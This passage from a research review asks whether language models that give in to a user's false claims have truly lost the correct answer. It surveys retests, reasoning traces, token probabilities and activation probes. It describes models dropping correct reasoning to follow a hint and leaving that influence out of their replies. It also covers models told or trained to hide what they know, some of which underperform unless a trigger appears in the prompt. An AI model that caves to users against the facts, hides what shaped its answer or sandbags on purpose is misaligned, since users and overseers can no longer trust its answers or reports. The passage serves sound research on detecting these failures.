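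Of Llama's 30 failures with the full history, 17 were the planted answer and 13 were neither the planted nor the correct answer. Llama gave fewer correct replies after seeing only its own correct answer (32) than after seeing a neutral history (42), which seems odd. The cause may be the final instruction to disregard earlier claims, since the only earlier claim was Llama's correct answer. But the difference between the 32 and the 41 correct replies in a fresh context was not significant after statistical correction either, so it may be chance.

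Starting a fresh context did not generally help larger models that companies run on their own servers. Dutta and colleagues tested six such models, which adopted the planted answer in 4% to 22% of eligible conversations, 87 in total. When asked to set aside the user's claims, with the history still in place, the models answered correctly in 79 of the 87. In a fresh context, they answered correctly in 75. Lost access to the right answer is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the cases in which these models gave in.

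Milder pressure also had a smaller lasting effect. When the user only said something like "I may be mistaken, but could the answer be…", Llama gave way on 47 questions. When asked again, it answered 32 of them correctly with the conversation history and 39 without it. In a related test that repeated the question in its original wording, Llama answered 24 of the 47 correctly right after giving way and 33 after five unrelated exchanges. The disagreement was still in the context, but its influence may have faded as the conversation continued.

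Dutta and colleagues measure only which answers a model gives after particular histories, and they state that their method does not examine how the model stores knowledge.

### How much depends on the script

The twelve alternative scripts mentioned earlier show how much these results depend on the user's exact words. Dutta and colleagues wrote these one-message objections before seeing any responses. The objections ranged from "I might be misremembering, but I think the answer is…" to a claim to have studied the topic extensively. The researchers tested every script on the same 100 questions and, for each model, kept only those it had first answered correctly in both wordings. This left 36 questions for Qwen 3.5 4B, 37 for Llama and 23 for DeepSeek-R1 8B.

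The scripts varied widely in their effect, which the average reductions reported earlier don't show. Compared with the standard contradiction, Qwen gave way 22 percentage points less often under the least effective script and 8 points more often under the most effective one. Llama gave way less often under every script than under the standard one, by 8 to 35 points. With so few questions, a single answer changes a rate by 3 or 4 points, so chance accounts for some of this spread.

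The script also determines which conversations enter the later tests, because those tests include only conversations in which the model gave way. A gentle script may select only the questions on which the model was least certain. A recovery rate therefore applies only to the conversations its script selected, and investigators should report it with the share of conversations in which the model gave way.

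In the conversations that these scripts produced, Qwen answered correctly 43 times out of 60 when the question followed immediately in its original wording, and all 60 times in a fresh context. DeepSeek answered correctly 45 times out of 50 with the history and all 50 times in a fresh context. Llama answered correctly only once in 70 conversations with the history, and 38 times in a fresh context. None of its 32 failures in a fresh context repeated the planted answer, so continued agreement with the user doesn't explain them. However, many of the 70 conversations used the same questions, so a few difficult ones could account for many of these failures.

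### What else the history contains

A conversation about Oasis includes the model's first answer, "Oasis", as well as the user's objections. A model that later returns to this answer may have copied it from the conversation rather than retrieved it from its weights. Success with the full history, including the 79 successes among the hosted models, is therefore weaker evidence that the model can still access the knowledge than it first appears.

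Some results from Llama 3.2 Instruct 1B fit this suspicion. In the later run, Dutta and colleagues asked it 16 questions that it had answered correctly in the earlier experiment. It answered only 4 correctly when given the question alone, but 9 when given the whole hostile conversation, which included its earlier correct answer. To rule out copying, an investigator can keep the objections and replace the model's first answer with a neutral acknowledgment. None of the four histories in the controlled comparison was built this way.

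Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how strongly a model's own answer influences what it says next. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, that supported its choice, opposed it or recommended nothing, and asked for a final choice. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

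Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the advice did not oppose it. Kumaran and colleagues used the condition with a hidden answer and no recommendation as their baseline, because any changes there must come from sampling or small differences in the prompt. Running a neutral prompt twice serves the same purpose.

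Once a model has adopted the user's wrong answer, its own reply may also keep it from correcting the mistake. In the earlier run on the 46 Llama conversations, Dutta and colleagues replaced only the user's last message with neutral text, and correct answers rose from 7 to 9. When they deleted both that message and the model's false reply, correct answers rose to 20. This suggests that the false reply contributed to the error, although the two edits also changed the conversation's length by different amounts.

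Models can carry their own mistakes forward even without pressure. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations, describes a user who asked for code that used one plotting method and later for code that used another. The model copied a setting from its earlier code into the new program, where the setting caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

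*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the idea more generally. If *U* is everything the user has written and *A* is everything the model has written, then on average

P(correct | *U*, *A*) < P(correct | *U*).

As evidence, it cites Huang and colleagues, who found that keeping earlier replies can lower accuracy on mathematics problems. In ordinary conversations, however, they found that removing all the model's replies slightly reduced the quality of its later answers, while replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often improved it. The inequality probably holds when users reveal a problem step by step and the model guesses too early, but not for every conversation.

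A fresh context may raise a score because it removes the model's earlier mistakes, and an investigator could wrongly credit the removal of pressure. A calm conversation of the same length, with the same number of model replies, is a better comparison than an empty one.

How the conversation history presents a false claim also matters. Dutta and colleagues took 167 conversations in which Qwen 3.5 4B or Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B had given in to a false claim, and rewrote the claim either as an assertion or as a quotation marked as unverified. The models gave the false answer in 70 conversations with the assertion and 13 with the quotation. Nearly all of this difference came from Llama. Both versions contained the false answer, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. However, the quotation also warned the model not to trust the claim, so either the warning or the lack of endorsement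 could have reduced the number of false answers.

### Telling a model to ignore the pressure

Shnaidman tested seven models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, comparing instructions that keep the pressure in the context with edits that remove it. Each model answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro. The user argued for a randomly chosen wrong option in three increasingly forceful messages and then withdrew the pressure.

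The measure is the *hysteresis gap*, named after the tendency of some physical systems to keep a trace of a force after it has gone. Let *w* be the wrong answer that the user pushed. Then

gap = p(*w* after the attempted recovery) − p(*w* with no pressure).

Subtracting the second term matters because models assign some wrong answers a fairly high probability even without pressure. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer without pressure, after the strongest message, and after the user asked the model to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier preference.

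| Model | Benchmark | No pressure | Pressure | Reset request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.058 |
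| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.085 | 0.972 | 0.267 | 0.182 |

The reset request hardly helped Qwen2.5 1.5B, which still missed 85% of the TruthfulQA questions it had answered correctly without pressure. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figure was 10%. On MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions, even the 14B model remained substantially less accurate than it was without pressure.

Shnaidman counted a combination of model and benchmark as restored only if its gap was at most 0.025 in either direction, its accuracy was no more than one point below its original level, and three other properties of its probabilities were close to their original values. A reset request, a retraction by the user ("I was wrong earlier") and a warning in the system message each restored 2 of the 14 combinations. Asking the model to check the facts for itself restored 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11,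 and replacing it with a list of the question, the options and a note that user claims were excluded restored 12. Removing the history altogether restored all 14.

The contrast is real, but these counts exaggerate how badly the instructions failed. Qwen2.5 14B recovered almost completely on TruthfulQA but still failed the test because its gap was 0.037. At most one combination meets the stated criteria after a reset request, according to the published gaps and accuracies. The second one counted may be Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, which gave the wrong answer a lower probability than before the pressure. The perfect score for deleting the pressure is uninformative because the resulting prompt was identical to the original.

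Removing the messages gradually gives more useful evidence. For five combinations with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history. It fell to 0.408 without the strongest message, to 0.278 without the two strongest, and to 0.001 without any of the three. All these conditions ended with the same reset request, so the remaining messages must account for the difference. Those messages included both the user's claims and the model's earlier replies, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate their effects.

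### Why the shift is more than cosmetic

The probabilities in Shnaidman's experiment are evidence against the idea that the model still favors the correct answer and only words it in a way the marker rejects. The program compared the probabilities of the option letters directly, so it had no apologies or long sentences to misread, and the probability moved specifically towards the answer the user had pushed.

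Two controls make the option-label problem seen in StressPrompt less likely here. After calm conversations of the same length, the average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 after pressure, so a longer conversation alone didn't disturb the scores. In a separate test of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Shnaidman shuffled the letters after the pressure. The model chose the old letter about as often as chance, but it chose the answer it had been pushed toward, now under a new letter, 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro. The pressure therefore moved the model toward the answer's content, not just its letter.

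Some of that attraction comes from having the wrong answer in the context. A single neutral remark that some people mention the answer left a gap of 0.165, more than half the gap after three rounds of pressure. When the remark added that the answer was unsupported or incorrect, the gap was 0.072. The remarks appeared once and the pressure three times, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of insistence from that of repetition.

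The probabilities don't show whether retrieval failed, because a model that is about to repeat the user's answer will assign it a high probability even if it could still retrieve the right one. Shnaidman also rescaled the probabilities of the displayed letters so that they add up to 1, which hides any tendency to refuse or hedge.

### When the remedy supplies the answer

One of Shnaidman's conditions appears to show that memory can recover while all the pressure remains in place. The final message kept the reset request and added a block of "trusted evidence". Accuracy across the 14 combinations rose from 0.368 with the reset request alone to 0.929 with the evidence, and the model favored the pushed answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%.

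But Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmark's reference material or its correct answers, so a model could score well by reading the answer in the prompt, even if it had never known it. This almost certainly happened on MMLU-Pro, where the seven models averaged about 37% without any pressure and 90% with the evidence. Recovered memory can't explain a score so far above what the models achieved without pressure. Shnaidman presents the condition as an upper limit on what reliable evidence could achieve, and it does show that the models could use a correct source despite the earlier pressure.

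An instruction meant to recover lost knowledge shouldn't contain the answer or narrow the choice of answers. Tulving and Pearlstone had the same concern, so they checked whether category names had merely helped students guess. Researchers can test an instruction by giving it to a model that fails the question even in a calm, fresh context. If that model then answers correctly, the instruction is supplying information.

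Deleting the conversation can remove information the model needs. Huang and colleagues found that deleting all earlier messages substantially lowered the quality of replies in real conversations, although 36.4% of the later requests made sense on their own. Dutta and colleagues tested an automatic reset that activated whenever a model changed its answer. It asked the question in two fresh contexts and returned an answer only if both replies agreed. In tests where the user's corrections were right, the reset reduced the number of correct final answers from 163 out of 200 to zero because it discarded those corrections. A fresh context is useful for finding out what a model has stored, but using one to repair a conversation can make the model's answers worse.

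All these experiments challenged an answer or offered a different one, and none used threats or insults. The same design would work for threats and insults. After a model fails a question that came with a threat, an investigator can save the conversation with the threat still in it and calmly repeat the question. A matching conversation with neutral text in place of the threat would show how often a second attempt succeeds without one. If the model kept failing only in the conversation with the threat, agreement with the user could not be the cause, though refusal or a shortcut still might be.

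## Reading the answer from reasoning traces, token probabilities and activations

Asking a question again tests what a model can do after it has failed. The failed response may contain evidence that the right answer was available. An investigator can read the reasoning trace and, with open models, record the probability of each possible answer and the model's activations.

### Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer

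*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared reasoning traces with final answers over nine rounds of conversation. The model answered a question in the first round. In each of the next eight, the user objected and repeated the question. The objections came in random order and included "Are you sure?", "That is a stupid response! Think again.", a claim that most people disagreed, and two messages that named a wrong answer. None contained new evidence, and the whole conversation stayed in the context.

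For every round, Li and colleagues recorded whether the reasoning trace ended on the correct answer and whether the final answer was correct. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, read each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer, and either named the option the trace ended on or reported no clear conclusion. The most important case is a trace that ends on the correct answer followed by a wrong final answer, because it suggests that the model could still work out the answer under pressure.

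Qwen3-32B was also the model tested in one conversation about where tonsillar tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", its reasoning trace ended with the correct answer, "The answer is C", but its reply gave D.

The main measurement is taken at the first flip, the first round in which a model gives a wrong answer to a question it initially got right. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace was still correct at that point. MT-Consistency is a set of four-option general-knowledge questions.

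| Benchmark | Thinking | Questions that flipped | Number of flips | Trace still correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 12.0% | 67 | 50.7% (39–62) |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 179 | 12.8% (9–19) |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 40 | 50.0% (35–65) |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 82 | 14.6% (9–24) |
| GSM8K | on | 4.3% | 25 | 32.0% (17–52) |

When the researchers removed the options from MT-Consistency and let the model answer in words, the figure was 55.1%, so the mismatch doesn't depend on option letters. They say the figure is lower for GSM8K because an arithmetic answer is the last step of the working and has less room to differ from it. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only 25 flips.

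Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer, because the share of flips with a correct trace collapses when thinking is off. But the flip rates suggest that thinking mainly prevented flips where the reasoning didn't end on the right answer, which left mismatches, where it did, as a larger share of the rest. On MT-Consistency, 12.0% of questions flipped with thinking on, and about half of those had a correct trace. Mismatches were therefore about 6% of all questions, compared with about 4% with thinking off. The other flips fell from about 26% of questions with thinking off to 6% with it on. On MMLU-Pro, mismatches were also only slightly more common with thinking on, at about 9% of questions compared with 5%. With thinking off there is also no separate trace, so the judge presumably read whatever reasoning appeared in the reply, and a short reply has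 little room for a contradiction.

A second judge, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with the first judge's labels. It read 100 of the traces that the first judge had matched with the correct answer even though the final answer was wrong. It named the same option for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and named a different option for one. But both judges read traces that Li and colleagues had cut to 6,000 characters. If a longer trace reached the right answer early and abandoned it later, both judges could have missed the change. Investigators should therefore give the judge the whole trace, or at least its end.

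Evidence from other models is limited. The trace was correct in 12 of 14 flips by GPT-OSS-20B on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B reasoned in its visible reply instead of a separate trace, and that reasoning was correct in 4 of 21 flips on MT-Consistency and 2 of 9 on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues suggest that mismatches between reasoning and answer depend on having a separate trace, but they treat these small samples only as supporting evidence.

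A correct trace is strong evidence that the answer was accessible under pressure, unless the model copied it from its own first reply, which was still in the context. In the tonsil trace, the model wrote "The user's initial answer was correct", apparently mistaking its own first reply for the user's.

### Reasoning that gives way to a hint

A model can also reach the right answer in its trace and then abandon it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the hinted answer instead of the correct one.

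On a question about airway anatomy, Step-3.5-Flash recalled in its trace that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. The trace continued, "But the answer key says C", and the final reply was just "C". Li and colleagues' judge would probably have classed this trace as wrong because it ended on C. But the model had retrieved the relevant fact with the hint in its context, so it had changed how it responded rather than lost access to the answer.

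Investigators should therefore record whether a trace reaches the right answer at any point, its final answer, and any stated reason for abandoning the right one. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study by Young, has a useful rule for identifying that reason. Its judge models count a hint as a reason only if the trace relies on it to reach the answer, not if the trace mentions the hint and then rejects it or checks it independently.

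Young found the bronchus case among more than 60 responses he examined closely, and he doesn't estimate how often models reason correctly before following a hint. His main figure is that in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases, the trace contained a keyword related to the hint but the reply did not. This suggests that replies often leave out the hint's influence, but not that the model had found the right answer. Some of the keywords, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", can also appear in ordinary reasoning.

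Final replies can also be misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 gave a medical reason for the correct option, B, in its trace. In its reply, it chose the hinted option, D, and supported it with a mechanism that did not appear in the trace. A marker who read only the reply might conclude that the model misunderstood the physiology.

The absence of a right answer from the trace proves much less than its presence, because a trace is generated text, not a complete record of the model's computation. In 11.8% of Young's cases, neither the trace nor the reply contained a hint keyword, although the model had chosen the hinted answer. The model may have made some of these mistakes on its own, but in other cases the hint may have influenced it without being mentioned.

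### The probability of the right letter

Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the conversation and the trace, followed by a short lead-in to the answer, and recorded the probability of each valid answer letter as the next token. They describe the test as covering 12,600 rounds, but the published results for the three combinations below come from 477 rounds.

| Trace | Final answer | Cases | Average probability of correct letter | Correct letter most probable |
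|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 200 | 0.96 | 98.0% |
| right | wrong | 80 | 0.82 | 83.8% |
| wrong | right | 197 | 0.05 | 1.5% |

In 84% of the cases where the reasoning trace was right but the final answer was wrong, the correct letter was still the most probable one. The figure ranged from 83.8% to 91.2% across four lead-ins, including one the model had generated itself. Li and colleagues infer that the model had the correct answer available but something overrode it, perhaps attention to a wrong letter the user had suggested.

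The problem with this explanation is that the probabilities at the answer position already include any effect of attention to the user's messages. If the researchers measured the position where the model actually wrote its answer, only sampling could have come between those probabilities and the written answer.

Sampling could explain some cases. When the correct letter has a probability of 0.82, the system will pick another about once in five tries, and these errors would fall in the table's second row because it contains only wrong answers. The model may also write a few words before it names an option, so that the probability is measured at the wrong position, as in option-label scoring. A grader may also have misread some of the final replies.

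In the table's last row, where the trace was wrong but the final answer was right, the correct letter was almost never the most probable. This suggests that the measured probabilities follow the trace whatever the model goes on to answer, so the test may be little more than a second way of reading the trace. Li and colleagues don't say whether they used shortened traces here too. If they did, the model may have been continuing from a conclusion that the full trace later revised.

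*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) showed a model correct working with the last sentence changed to state a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 97% with the original last sentence to 28%, and the model gave that wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials. The opening sentence of a reply could similarly lead a model to answer wrongly despite a correct reasoning trace, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened in Li and colleagues' conversations.

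An investigator can settle the question by saving the probabilities during the original response and reading them where the letter appears. Regenerating the reply several times from the end of the same full trace would show how often sampling alone produces the wrong letter. Even without these checks, the 84% figure shows that Qwen3-32B could usually give the right answer with the pressure in its context when it had to name a letter straight after a correct trace. In contrast, Shnaidman measured a lasting shift towards the user's answer after asking models to reset, with no trace before the letter.

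Li and colleagues also tried to correct the answers. When the trace and the final answer disagreed, they had the model regenerate its answer to match the letter on which the trace ended. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to but turned 56% from right to wrong, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19% and turned 35% from right to wrong, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K.

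They blame the traces, which contain both the user's wrong option and the right one, so the regenerated answer may pick up either. But the repair also applied when the trace was wrong and the answer right, and matching the trace would then make the right answer wrong, even if the repair worked perfectly. In the probability test, these cases outnumbered those with a right trace and a wrong answer by 197 to 80, although that sample may not reflect how common each kind was. A trace is useful for diagnosing a wrong answer when an investigator can check the answer against a key, but without one, the investigator can't tell from a disagreement whether the trace or the answer is right.

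### How a probe is trained and tested

Traces and answer probabilities both depend on text the model has written or is about to write. Researchers can look for information that doesn't appear in the text by using a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researcher runs the model on many questions, each followed by a candidate answer, and saves the activation vector *h* at the end of the answer. The probe computes a score between 0 and 1,

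s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b* so that *s* is close to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The language model's own weights don't change.

The researcher then tests the probe on questions it has not seen, because an activation vector has thousands of entries and a probe trained on a few hundred answers can separate the right ones from the wrong ones perfectly by fitting coincidences. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a probe had an AUROC of 1 on its training questions and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

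### Knowledge that models encode but don't express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to ask whether models encode more facts than they express. They measured knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's outputs, for example the probability that it generates the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe of the model's inner layers. They define a model as having hidden knowledge when the probe ranks answers better than any output-based score does.

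One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B included two right and four wrong, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by the probability of generating it, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

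Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on three models, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe's average K exceeded the best outside score by 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 14% for Llama 3 8B, and 40% across all three models. For about 9% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right, but when the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

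The training data make it doubtful that the probe learned only to prefer likely answers. Its examples of right answers were those the model was most likely to generate, and its wrong ones came from more random sampling. A probe that had learned only that preference would have ranked an answer the model never generated near the bottom.

This result is limited because the probe was given the right answer and only had to recognise it, which is easier than recalling it. The model might still be unable to produce that answer under any ordinary prompt. The experiment also applied no pressure, so the 40% gap is a baseline. To attribute the hiding of knowledge to stress, an investigator has to show that the gap is larger under a stress prompt than under a neutral one.

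Gekhman and colleagues built on *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers. Tran cites the same paper for the findings that information about truth is concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself and that probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to others. A probe may therefore fail on stressful prompts because it transfers poorly, even if the activations still contain the information.

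### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe trained on enough labelled examples can learn to do a task with little information from the model. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, for example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained probes to predict how strongly a reader would stress each word of an audiobook, on a three-level scale.

A neural-network probe on the activations of Qwen3.8 27B was right for 67.8% of words. The same kind of probe scored 66.6% when the researchers replaced the activations with random vectors, one for each word in the vocabulary. These vectors contained nothing from the language model, so the probe had learned nearly everything from the labelled words, and its accuracy was little evidence of what the model knew.

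A weaker, linear probe gave a more useful comparison. It scored 66.7% on the model's best layer and 62.9% on its input layer, which represents each word without its context. The difference of about 4 points reflects information the model added. When asked to label the words itself, with 500 examples in the prompt, the model scored 62.0%, no better than always giving each word its most common label.

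Control tasks like the random vectors show how well a probe can do without the relevant information. Another control shuffles the labels before training, so any remaining success must come from the method. A test of stress prompts could also include questions the model never answers correctly in any context. If the probe picks out the right answers to those too, it is probably responding to clues in the wording of the options.

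### A concealed information test for models

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) included such questions. Its method comes from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. Dingeto showed a model a question with several options and looked for the one that its activations marked as correct.

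He first collected questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide the answer. For each, he took the activation vector at the last token of the correct option and subtracted the average vector of the wrong options. The average of these differences over all the questions gives a direction *w*. On a new question, each option *j* with activation vector *x*ⱼ receives the score

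rⱼ = xⱼ · w,

and the option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise.

Dingeto then told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method still identified the correct option 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% for guessing. It also worked on models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger. After a procedure meant to remove knowledge from Gemma 2 9B's weights, however, the method identified the correct option only 39% of the time, down from 85%. That was about the same as on questions the model had never known. The method can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, at least in these cases.

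If a model in an experiment on lying has only two options and always gives the wrong one, a probe can find the right answer by detecting the planned reply and choosing the opposite. A probe of this kind scored 98.5% in one of Dingeto's tests. As a control, he trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, and its accuracy fell to chance. His own method passed the same test with four options, where knowing one wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one.

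The models in these experiments concealed answers because they were instructed or specially trained to. A threat or an insult might instead interfere with the step that makes the right option stand out, so the test might give different results and would be worth running on such prompts. If the test's success rate on questions the model got wrong under threat stayed near its rate for known answers, the model would still recognise the right answers. A fall towards the rate for unknown answers would suggest that recognition had failed, but only if the test still worked on other questions asked with the same threat.

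### The same questions before and after pressure

For each question, Tran collected a calm first answer and a second answer after the user had spoken again. He trained a probe to distinguish right from wrong first answers, then applied it without retraining to the second answers. The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and 200 trivia questions.

When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on unseen questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Tran argues that, after the first turn, the probe followed whichever answer the model kept rather than whether it was true. The probe's score also rose when the user merely asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. The drop in AUROC therefore may not mean that the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

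Another measure from the same conversations supports Tran's interpretation. He asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". This probability separated right from wrong answers about equally well before and after the pressure (AUROC 0.85 and 0.86). On answers that changed from right to wrong, it fell by 0.85 on average. Qwen2.5 7B had adopted the user's answer but assigned a low probability to its being true, which fits capitulation better than lost access. However, only 30 answers changed in this way. The probability also fell by 0.17 on answers that were wrong throughout, so being contradicted may lower it whether or not the answer is true.

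The probe result doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rise on repeated wrong answers also appeared on unseen questions, and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched it. The results for Llama 3 8B gave some support. For Mistral 7B and Phi-4, the change became negative on unseen questions, and many of the probes trained on shuffled labels had done as well as the real one.

Changing the prompt can also shift a probe's scores without changing the information behind them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to chats. The direction that separated true from false stayed the same, but all the scores shifted, so the paper compared the gap between true and false statements instead. A stress prompt may cause a similar shift, so a lower score for the right answer means little if the scores for the wrong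 answers fell with it. The paper also warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

The conclusions a probe can support also depend on what it was trained to predict. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of each sentence in traces produced when a user suggested a wrong answer. The probes predicted the logarithm of P(correct) / P(suggested), which measures the model's preference between the two answers, and explained up to 74% of its variation. Such probes can show at which sentence a model begins to lean towards the user's answer, but not whether it has lost the right one, because they learned to predict what the model would say.

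### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a classifier can extract information from the model's activations. The model's later layers may not use that information. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis express the same reservation about their results, so they don't claim that the model can use its information about emphasis when it writes.

Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the answer. Dingeto added his recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions of matched size. Adding a direction associated with writing the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction wasn't just pushing the model towards a particular letter. With the same intervention,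 Phi-4 chose the targeted wrong option 12.2% of the time.

These results show that the direction can influence the model's choice, though it failed to do so in most cases. They don't show that the direction is necessary for finding the right answer. Dingeto tested this by removing the direction and checking whether the model stopped finding right answers, but the result was inconclusive. The model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

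An intervention meant to recover answers under stress can also supply the answers, as a prompt can. If an investigator strengthens the activations at "Oasis" and the model then answers "Oasis", the result is weak evidence of what the model could access on its own.

To avoid this, researchers can use one set of questions to calculate a direction that separates threatening from neutral prompts, then remove it while the model answers a different set under threat. Because the direction comes from other questions, it contains no answers to the new ones. Shen and colleagues' stress vector could be used for this test. If removing the direction restores correct answers more often than removing random directions does, something in the model's response to the threat was suppressing them. The comparison with random directions is essential because, in Miao and colleagues' experiment on refusals, a random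 push had nearly the same effect as the intended one.

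## When the prompt impairs retrieval or reasoning itself

Marking answers for content doesn't always recover the points a model loses when text is added to its prompt, so the added text sometimes changes more than how the model presents its answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense, random strings of three to eight letters, in front of benchmark questions and had a judge model mark the answers. On some factual questions, the share of correct answers collapsed. The nonsense contained no threat, claim or instruction, so the models had no user's opinion to agree with and no obvious reason to refuse.

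Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten nonsense texts. If Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question *i*, then

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average fall on the worst-affected 10% of questions.

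Random sampling alone would make both numbers positive, so Zhang and colleagues estimated how large each would be if the nonsense had no effect and subtracted that estimate from it. The table shows five models' results on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense (%) | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
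| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral Large 3's average score fell by less than 2 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 52 points. A model also classified GPT-5.4's new errors on questions whose accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On SimpleQA, 96.0% of these errors were false facts. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% were mistakes in calculation. The nonsense therefore disturbed both recall and multi-step work, and the answers were actually wrong rather than correct but awkwardly formatted.

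The same nonsense raised accuracy on other questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA. Different models lost different questions, with an average correlation of 0.00 on SimpleQA. Questions that a model had answered inconsistently without the nonsense tended to change more. This suggests that right and wrong answers were often close in probability, so that almost any added text could change which one the model gave. Because a neutral prompt can also change individual answers, an investigator shouldn't attribute such changes to a threat without comparing it with several neutral texts.

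### How added text can interfere

Added text can interfere with a model's computation by competing for attention. The attention step gives each earlier token a score *s* and divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A little relevant-looking material can do as much harm as a lot of nonsense. Suppose the number a model needs has an attention score of 8 and every irrelevant token has a score of 0. With 100 irrelevant tokens, the number receives 97% of the attention weight. With 10,000, it receives 23%. If 100 irrelevant tokens resemble the number closely enough to score 4 each, the number receives 35%. These figures are invented, and real models perform many attention steps in parallel, some of which may ignore filler well.

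Long inputs also put the question far from the material it refers to. If a model rarely had to connect tokens that far apart during training, it may do so less accurately. A long document can lead the model to misread the task and continue or summarise the document instead of answering the question.

Small drops in accuracy at each step can add up to a large drop overall. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 82% of the time. If added text lowers that probability to 0.93, it solves the problem 48% of the time. In practice, errors aren't independent, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of the input for later steps.

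### Length without distraction

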